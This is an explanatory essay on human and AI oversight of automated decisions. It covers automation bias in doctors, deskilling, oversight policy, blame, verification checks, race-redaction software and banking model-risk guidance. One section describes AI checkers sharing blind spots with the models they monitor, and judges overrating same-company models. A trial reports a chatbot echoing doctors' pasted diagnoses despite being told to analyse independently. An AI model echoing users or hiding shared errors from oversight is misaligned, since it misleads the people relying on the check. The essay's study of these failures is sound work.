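*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

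| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced readers therefore got only about two of the 12 misleading cases right, while the most experienced got between five and six. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but warns against applying the percentages directly to practice.

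The experiment used no real AI system, and its 30% error rate in the later cases is high, especially after ten flawless ones. The readers also never graded mammograms without a suggestion, so the study can't show how well they would have done alone. After years of false alarms, Urbanside's breast radiologists mostly ignored their tool. How much people defer to a tool probably depends on what they have seen it do, and the readers in the experiment first saw only correct suggestions.

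*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes an experiment with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice improved their chance of an accurate decision tenfold (presumably in the odds), while wrong advice pushed their accuracy below baseline. The review also cites evidence that people defer more when an output is harder to check, which fits the difference between Urbanside's lung and bone-age groups. That evidence suggests that people are most likely to give up their own judgement in the cases where an overseer's judgement would be most useful.

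#### Doctors with training in AI

Training may not solve the problem. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that tested this with ChatGPT-4o. The participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed up to six written cases and could ignore the chatbot's advice. Half of the doctors received only sound advice, while the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

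The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports results for 44 doctors. Those given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 21. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice the overall gap. The doctors given flawed advice scored much higher than they would have by copying every error, but the errors still lowered their scores substantially despite 20 hours of training.

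The trial is small, and it compares bad advice only with good advice. An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), assigned 50 American doctors to work with or without GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so the doctors who had access to it evidently left much of its good advice unused.

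Training seems to change that. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 60 doctors with training in AI. Those who could use GPT-4o scored about 71%, and those with only conventional resources scored about 43%. But doctors who accepted whatever the model suggested would also have improved a great deal if it was usually right, and would have done worse when it was wrong. Training may therefore teach people to use a model more without teaching them when to doubt it. This is only a possible reading, because the trials used different doctors, cases and models.

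Explanations might help people tell good advice from bad, but the evidence is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors made about 2,000 assessments of radiology cases, either without AI help or with different kinds of AI output. A step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by about 12% compared with no AI help, and it worked better than a bare diagnosis or a list of alternatives. Both findings may hold, because radiologists can check steps against the image, whereas people can't check a fluent explanation of something they can't see.

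#### Trials outside the laboratory

Planted errors make a trial efficient but rather artificial, and most of these doctors worked from written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice by giving doctors suggestions during a live, simulated consultation, and it still found a sign of over-reliance.

A trial in real clinics is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that helped patients prepare to see a specialist. To check whether specialists were copying the chatbot's assessments, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by specialists who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. The classifier did little better than guessing. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment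 plans, and they describe this as compelling evidence against direct copying.

That conclusion seems fair for the group as a whole. The test is less informative about oversight, because the specialists' notes might look the same if the chatbot's assessments usually matched what they would have written on their own. To learn whether a specialist would catch a bad assessment, somebody would have to follow the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

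### What happens to the overseer's own skill

An overseer who judges a tool's output by their own expertise has to gain that expertise and then keep it. The bank's partitioned juniors may not have gained it. A 2025 study of colonoscopy attracted attention because it seemed to show doctors losing their expertise within months. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark likely growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined what happened when doctors who had begun using such software worked without it.

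Researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex.

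The study was observational and compared two periods, so any other change between them could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. Doctors with a heavier workload may have found fewer growths because they were tired or rushed. He also thought three months was a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill.

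The colonoscopies with AI provide another reason for doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those, which was also below the earlier rate of 28.4% without AI. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of software raises detection, so a lower rate in both groups suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. But the difference is small enough to be chance, so this doesn't rule out an effect of AI.

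Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to searching less carefully because the software would mark what they missed, a habit they might break within weeks. A better study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to go without it over the same months, then test both groups without it. Repeating the test later would help show whether any loss lasted. Until someone does this, the Polish study is a good reason to look for loss of skill, but it is weak evidence of how large or common that loss is.

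### Approval for flawed systems

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that weak oversight can be worse than none. He reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used in government decisions, such as who gets bail or welfare. His first objection was that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. The experiments with doctors broadly support this, although they concern different tasks.

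His second objection was that the policies can give agencies a legitimate-looking reason to use algorithms they might otherwise have had to reject. Suppose an algorithm makes too many mistakes to run on its own, but the policy allows it because the agency promises that an official will review every result. If the official rarely catches a mistake, the public gets nearly the same errors as it would have without the review. Power made a similar argument about audits.

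Green proposed that before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency should have to justify using it, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review the case. He didn't conclude that governments should remove the official and let the algorithm decide. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't itself require a trial showing that overseers catch errors. The Act does require providers to meet other standards, including for accuracy, so Article 14 doesn't excuse a poor system. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one expert complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

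His argument is strongest when an agency would not have risked using an algorithm without the promise of a human check. It would be weaker if agencies usually rejected algorithms after finding that officials couldn't correct them.

### Who gets the blame

The overseer may also be held responsible for errors they could not have prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that in a highly automated system the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

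One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only the command to close the valve, not the valve's position. The operators made serious mistakes, partly because they had good reason to trust the panel. Much of the blame fell on them because they were formally in charge, even though the information they had about the system was wrong.

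Whether it is fair to blame someone for a system's error depends on whether they could realistically have noticed it, judged it and acted in time. The solicitors in *Cork v Smith* could have looked up the rule for free in a few minutes, so it seems fair to hold them responsible for not doing so. It would be much less fair to blame a breast radiologist who had three minutes and a screen full of false marks. An employer who names someone as overseer but denies them the means to notice, judge or act on errors has made them a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

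People may also respond less favorably to overseers who disagree with an AI. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having had a lung scan. Participants' average agreement with the radiologist was 4.01 on a six-point scale when the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI, and between 4.55 and 4.63 when the radiologist recommended more testing, agreed with the AI or worked without it. Participants also thought less of the radiologist who recommended less testing.

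The drop was about half a point, and real patients who know their doctor may react differently from these imaginary ones. Still, overruling an alarm could lower the radiologist's ratings but not raise them. If that happens in practice, a radiologist who is free to override a tool may find it easier to order the extra test.

### What oversight still achieves

Elish's argument is about misplaced responsibility, which removing the overseer would not correct. A patient harmed by a bad recommendation needs someone who can investigate it, explain what happened and change the treatment. A named overseer gives the patient someone to go to first. The role can also give the overseer grounds to demand better information or a lighter caseload, provided the organisation shares the responsibility.

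People do catch some errors, too. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications using an algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm was already very accurate, but people and algorithm together did better than either alone. The improvement came from a few cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far when it claims that there is no evidence that oversight works.

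Too much disagreement with the algorithm made the decisions worse. To see why, suppose the algorithm gets 95 of 100 loan decisions right. If an evaluator overrides four decisions, three of which the algorithm got wrong, the total rises to 97. Overriding 20 at random would instead fix about one mistake and spoil about 19 correct decisions, leaving about 77 right. Overseers therefore have to be more selective about what they override when the algorithm is more accurate.

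Lu's evaluators managed this partly by spotting contradictions. The researchers varied whether people could see the main factors behind a recommendation. When people could see them, they didn't override the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to override, particularly those in which the factors seemed inconsistent with one another. They needed to know about lending and to see enough of the algorithm's reasons to notice when those reasons conflicted, but they didn't need to know how the algorithm had calculated anything.

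The interview gives no effect sizes, and it comes from Lu's own university. Loan approvals are also easier to check than many professional judgements, because the lender eventually sees whether the borrower repays or defaults. Lenders usually never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

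## Which checks give real grounds for trust?

A check is informative about an error only if it would probably fail when the error is present. A lender's repayment records, for example, can't show that its algorithm rejects good applicants, because they cover only people who received loans. A check must also usually pass when the tool is right, because one that always fails can't distinguish a right tool from a wrong one.

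### Would the check fail if the tool were wrong?

The hypothetical valuation tool took the mean of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 20 and valued a company at $500 million. Suppose the firm later finds that the median suits such companies better, so the right figure was $400 million. Most of the analyst's checks would have passed despite this error.

The $500 million result looked plausible, but $400 million would have too. Someone glancing at the result would notice if a misplaced decimal point had turned it into $5 billion, but a 25% error is too small to stand out. Checking the inputs against their sources would catch a 20 typed as a 2, but it would miss this error because the inputs were right.

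How much trust a supervisor's signature justifies depends on what the supervisor did before signing. It gives stronger grounds for trust if the junior first had to defend the reasoning, as juniors did in the bank's co-construction groups, and almost none if the supervisor only glanced at the final figure. When a supervisor has approved 200 valuations in a row, the firm can't tell from the signatures whether the juniors are excellent or the supervisor isn't reading their work.

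A known-answer test runs the tool on a case whose correct result the tester already knows. The case needs to be one where a right tool and a wrong tool would give different results. Peers at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are a poor choice because their mean and median are both 8. If the fifth peer is changed to 20, a tool that uses the median should still produce 8, but this one produces 10, which is the mean.

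Independent recalculation works best when the second person doesn't copy the method. A colleague who follows the tool's manual will also take the mean and get $500 million. If the colleague instead starts from the five peers and chooses their own method, they may well take the median, and then the two people have to explain a $100 million gap between their results.

Changing one assumption shows how much the answer depends on it. Removing the most expensive peer company cuts the valuation from $500 million to $375 million. If that company's multiple had been 10, removing it would have cut the valuation only from $400 million to $375 million. The bigger drop is a good reason to look at that company, though it doesn't show which valuation is right.

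Planted errors test the reviewers rather than the tool. The firm could put an error in each of 20 finished valuations, send them through normal review and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch five, the firm learns that its review misses about three quarters of errors like those. It learns much less about other errors, including any it hasn't thought of and so can't plant.

A trial on local cases can reveal errors that nobody anticipated. The firm compares the tool's figures for the firm's past deals with the prices buyers paid, and any large gap is worth investigating. How much the trial can prove depends on the number and kinds of cases.

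### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a firm tests a tool on 300 cases and finds no failures. If the tool failed 1% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300. With a higher failure rate, that chance would be even smaller. So the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%.

Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after *n* tests without a failure, the upper bound is about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.) A single failure in 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 tests without a failure, which is more than many firms could run.

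The rule is valid only if the test cases represent the cases the tool will meet, failures occur independently, and the testers would recognise a failure. It does not apply to cases unlike those in the test. If only 15 of the 300 companies had one very expensive peer, the bound for companies of that kind is 3/15, or 20%, and if none did, the test gives no bound for them.

The rule also stops working if a developer finds failures, fixes them and reruns the same 300 cases. The developer has fitted the tool to those cases, so a clean second run is weak evidence about new cases. This problem affects one of the more thorough recent validations of an AI tool in public use.

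### Software that hides race from prosecutors

Since January 2025, California has required prosecutors to make an initial charging decision using reports that conceal the race of the people involved. They decide only whether to charge the suspect, and the same prosecutor then reviews the full file.

The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) told prosecutors' offices to remove three "direct means" of identifying race: stated race or ethnicity, names, and skin colour or complexion. Removing indirect clues was optional. Offices were supposed to validate any software used for this on a representative set of documents before relying on it, and to monitor it afterwards. The guidelines called for a low error rate but didn't give a number.

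Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, a program they had developed. It uses GPT-4.1 to find clues to race in a police report and replace them with neutral labels. Half of California's 58 counties reported using bc2, and prosecutors relied on it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. For their tests, they obtained 4,879 police reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states.

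They tested redaction on 1,067 of these, leaving out short narratives and reports that were already partly redacted. A narrative counted as a failure if bc2 missed even one item on its list, which also includes locations. With its original instructions, bc2 failed on 30.0% of narratives. For example, it sometimes missed abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white female, and it left in foreign-language passages that could reveal ethnicity. After the researchers revised the instructions, the failure rate fell to 6.7%, or 3.3% for the three categories the state requires.

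Both of those examples concern explicit mentions of race, which initially survived in only 0.5% of narratives. Most of the improvement came from names, where failures fell from 11.1% to 2.1%, and locations, where they fell from 21.6% to 3.8%.

Walia and colleagues acknowledge that 6.7% may be too low, because they measured the improvement on the same reports in which they had found the errors. But many of the remaining failures were borderline, such as the name of a county, which bc2 leaves in on purpose. California offices reported incomplete redaction in about 0.7% of the reports that bc2 processed. The program may do better in daily use than in the test, or busy prosecutors may not report every name they see.

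#### The clues that the rules leave in

Software could follow California's rules perfectly and still leave clues to race. To measure these clues, Walia and colleagues used 1,445 reports, each about one arrested person whose race was recorded. An AI model, Grok 4.3, scored many kinds of clue, from names and neighbourhoods to clothing and pets. The researchers used the scores to predict whether each person was non-White, then calculated how well the predictions ranked people arrested in the same county.

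| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything in the original report | 0.821 |
| What the state's required redactions leave | 0.702 |
| What bc2's wider redactions leave | 0.627 |
| Only basics, such as the alleged offence | 0.529 |

The last row is a floor, because a prosecutor has to know the basic facts. The original reports are 0.292 above it. The required redactions remove 0.119 of that, leaving about three fifths of the racial signal. bc2 also removes locations, hairstyles and eye colour, which eliminates 43.1% of what is left.

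These figures assume perfect redaction, because the researchers withheld whole categories of clue from the prediction instead of using bc2's actual output. The remaining signal therefore comes from a fault in the state's list, which a test of whether the software follows the list could not have revealed. The researchers found the fault by testing whether the rule achieved its purpose, as well as whether the software complied with it.

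California may still have reason to leave some clues in, because a prosecutor may need a victim's exact words even if the dialect hints at race. The test measured how well an AI model could infer race, and experienced prosecutors may be better or worse at it. The team recently finished a randomised trial on a separate question, whether hiding race changes who gets charged.

### When one AI checks another

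Reading every redacted narrative by hand would have taken too long, so Walia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 look for anything bc2 had missed. OpenAI makes both GPT-5.5 and the model inside bc2, and the researchers recognised that the two might miss the same things. A person therefore labelled 103 of the documents, and the team used those labels to correct the AI's error rates statistically. Only 25 of the 103 were as long as the narratives in the main test. By the rule of three, even perfect agreement on those 25 would be compatible with disagreement on up to 12% of documents that long.

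Many businesses use one AI to check another without human labels. In a survey by the research company GWI, 56% of UK business leaders had relied on faulty AI output for at least one major decision (Woollacott, 2026, *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*). A second AI can be a good safeguard if it makes different mistakes from the first.

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and a second AI checks its answers. If the two AIs have independent blind spots, the checker misses 20 of the errors, so 2% of all the answers are wrong and undetected. If they share blind spots, the checker misses 80, so the figure is 8%. In both cases, the user sees two AIs agreeing and probably feels much safer, but in the second case the error rate has only fallen from 10% to 8%.

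False alarms matter too. If the better checker also rejects one in ten of the 900 correct answers, it flags 90 good answers along with 80 bad ones, and somebody has to work out which are which.

#### How often AIs make the same mistakes

AI checkers seem to share many blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Part of this agreement is unsurprising because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but a checker that chooses the same wrong answer as the model it is checking still won't catch the error.

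Kim and colleagues also had models mark other models' answers. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. The overrating was often worse when the same company had made both models.

A more accurate AI checker may still share errors with the model it checks. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

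Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found shared errors in newer models. They asked AI judges to pick the better of two responses, using pairs with a known correct answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

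Suppose two judges are each wrong on 8% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.6% of questions. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5%, so when one judge errs, the other does too roughly 60% of the time. A checker that missed 60% of the errors in the earlier example would let through errors in 6% of the answers, which is closer to the bad case than to the good one.

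Adding judges helps less than one would expect because their errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues estimated how many independent judges a group is equivalent to by dividing the number of judges, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. They made ten judges by giving each of five smaller models two styles of prompt. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges. The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.4. The formula describes how much statistical information the votes contain. It doesn't mean that three or four of those judges could replace all ten.

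Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, as with the radiologists' labels at Urbanside. Three good judges might all reject an official answer because it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues randomly altered up to 10% of the labels for the group of ten judges, and the correlation hardly changed. This result is less reassuring for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time, because a few bad labels could account for a large share of their apparent errors.

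Using a different kind of AI doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper, faster type of system for grading work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of the cheaper systems. Disagreement among the human graders may have contributed, but the study could not establish the cause.

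#### Making the second AI more useful

Mixing strong and weak models is one way to get more independent judgements, because weak models make different errors. However, they also make more errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Yet the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies on the same questions.

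The researchers recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes the judges share. Another option is to give the checker evidence that the first AI didn't use. For instance, a checker that looks up every citation in a legal database can find an invented case even if its underlying model would have invented the same one.

People can also miss the same things an AI misses. In some eye-screening programmes, an AI and a person both read each photograph, and a further reader settles disagreements. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* notes that this arrangement can correct the AI's errors only when the human readers don't make them as well. If the AI and the first person both miss a faint sign of disease, there is no disagreement about it for the further reader to settle.

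### Showing reasons and deciding first

A designer can try to make users better at checking the AI's answers instead of adding a checker. Two popular methods are to explain the AI's answer and to make users commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, summarises discouraging early experiments on AI explanations. Explanations could make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, they reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, an explanation of a route through a maze would help if a user could quickly trace it with a finger, but not if tracing it took as long as finding the way out.

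That result fits the radiologists' gains from step-by-step reasoning that they could compare with the image. It also fits the lung group's AI interrogation practices at Urbanside, which needed no explanation from the tool. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which users found it easier to verify an AI's data analysis when the system split the work into steps and assumptions that they could edit. An analyst who saw "average: mean" as an editable line could try the median in a few seconds.

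Most people who design explanations for AI don't seem to test whether the explanations help anyone. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7%, included tests of their methods with people. Many of the other papers may never have claimed that ordinary users could follow their explanations, but even among papers that did claim to make AI interpretable to humans, about half included no human test.

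#### Making users answer before the AI does

Making people decide first is a cognitive forcing function, a procedure that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. Medicine and aviation used such procedures, including checklists, long before generative AI. In early experiments with AI advice, these procedures reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. People often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

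Forcing functions don't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They did particularly badly with participants who didn't much enjoy thinking hard.

A newer trial casts doubt on whether it makes much difference if professionals form their own opinion before seeing the tool's. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see the opinion of a customised GPT-4 either before or after forming their own. On written cases based on real patients, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%. Those who decided first averaged 82%, up from 75% before they saw the AI's opinion. The difference of 3 percentage points between the groups could easily be chance, as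 its 95% confidence interval ran from about −2 to 8.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's advice first scored significantly higher, by about 9 points. This doesn't show that deciding first is a bad safeguard, because its main purpose is to protect against errors in the AI's advice, and the researchers didn't plant any. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so doctors who followed it closely would usually have gained.

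Doctors in the trial who decided before consulting the AI then pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but its list of diagnoses often matched them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the chat contained them and in 3% of the cases where it did not. The doctor may have thought that a second opinion confirmed the diagnosis, when the AI had partly repeated it.

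This should be fairly simple to fix. The software can produce the AI's opinion from the case alone, hide it until the doctor has answered, and then show both. Deciding first also took longer, by an average of 57 seconds a case, or 92 seconds after Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. Only the 92-second difference was statistically significant.

### Giving the checker power to change things

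A check can reveal an error and still change nothing. US bank regulators try to prevent this with the idea of "effective challenge", which became familiar to banks through the regulators' 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7. In April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which two other agencies also issued.

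The new guidance keeps effective challenge and defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. They need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. JPMorgan's reviewers, for example, accepted a plan to automate the spreadsheets in the bank's risk model, but the unit using the model never carried it out.

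These experts don't have to understand every step of a model. The regulators accept that comparing a model with others may sometimes be more practical than examining its theory. They also recommend testing alternative assumptions and comparing a model's estimates with what later happened. They expect banks to monitor models bought from vendors who won't reveal the code. Banks should also watch for several models that rely on the same data or assumptions, because one fault could affect them all. AI judges that share blind spots pose the same risk.

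The guidance is limited in both force and scope. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's model would probably be covered because it applied statistical theory, even though it ran in Excel. The invented valuation tool probably would not be, and neither would a chatbot that an analyst asked to do the same job.

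The regulators left these AI systems out because the systems are new and changing quickly, and told banks to decide on suitable controls themselves. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, notes that the agencies plan to ask for information about these systems. Until the agencies issue something further, a bank could subject an old statistical model to more formal challenge than a new chatbot its staff use every day.

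### What the checks cost

Looking at the result and matching the inputs are quick checks that catch gross errors, so they are worth keeping. The more informative checks take longer, and few of them have been properly tested in ordinary work.

| Check | Main cost | Evidence from real work |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer tests | Preparing realistic cases with trustworthy answers | Laboratories use them for DNA software, and they exposed the fault in brain-imaging packages |
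| Independent recalculation | Up to as much work as the first analysis | Running two DNA programs on one sample exposed large disagreements |
| Changing one assumption | A few minutes, plus the knowledge to pick the right one | Bank regulators recommend it, which isn't evidence of how many errors it catches |
| Planted errors | Staff time, some deception, and the risk that a planted error escapes | Experiments with doctors, mostly outside normal work |
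| Trials on local cases | Data, specialist staff and months of follow-up | Four US health systems tested Epic's newer sepsis model this way |
| A second AI | Little money, but people have to sort out false alarms | Walia and colleagues used one on real police reports, but most evidence comes from benchmarks |
| Explanations | Reading time, and false confidence if users can't check them | In a field experiment on loans, people who saw the main factors chose better cases to override |
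| Deciding first | Time and frustration | Urbanside's radiologists were supposed to do this, but nobody measured its effect on their diagnoses |
| Effective challenge | Experts with the authority to delay a project | Banks practise it, but JPMorgan's reviewers approved a faulty model |

Some of these checks need to be done only once for each version of a tool, while others must be repeated with every use. One person can run a known-answer test on a valuation tool, and everyone who uses that version benefits. A lawyer has to look up the citations in each new AI-written brief, even if earlier briefs were sound.

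One good test can also make the daily checks easier. After trying the valuation tool on peers at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 20, the firm could have it show the median alongside the mean whenever the two differ by more than 10%. The analyst would then see $400 million next to $500 million and could ask why they differ, without having to know in advance that the choice of average mattered.
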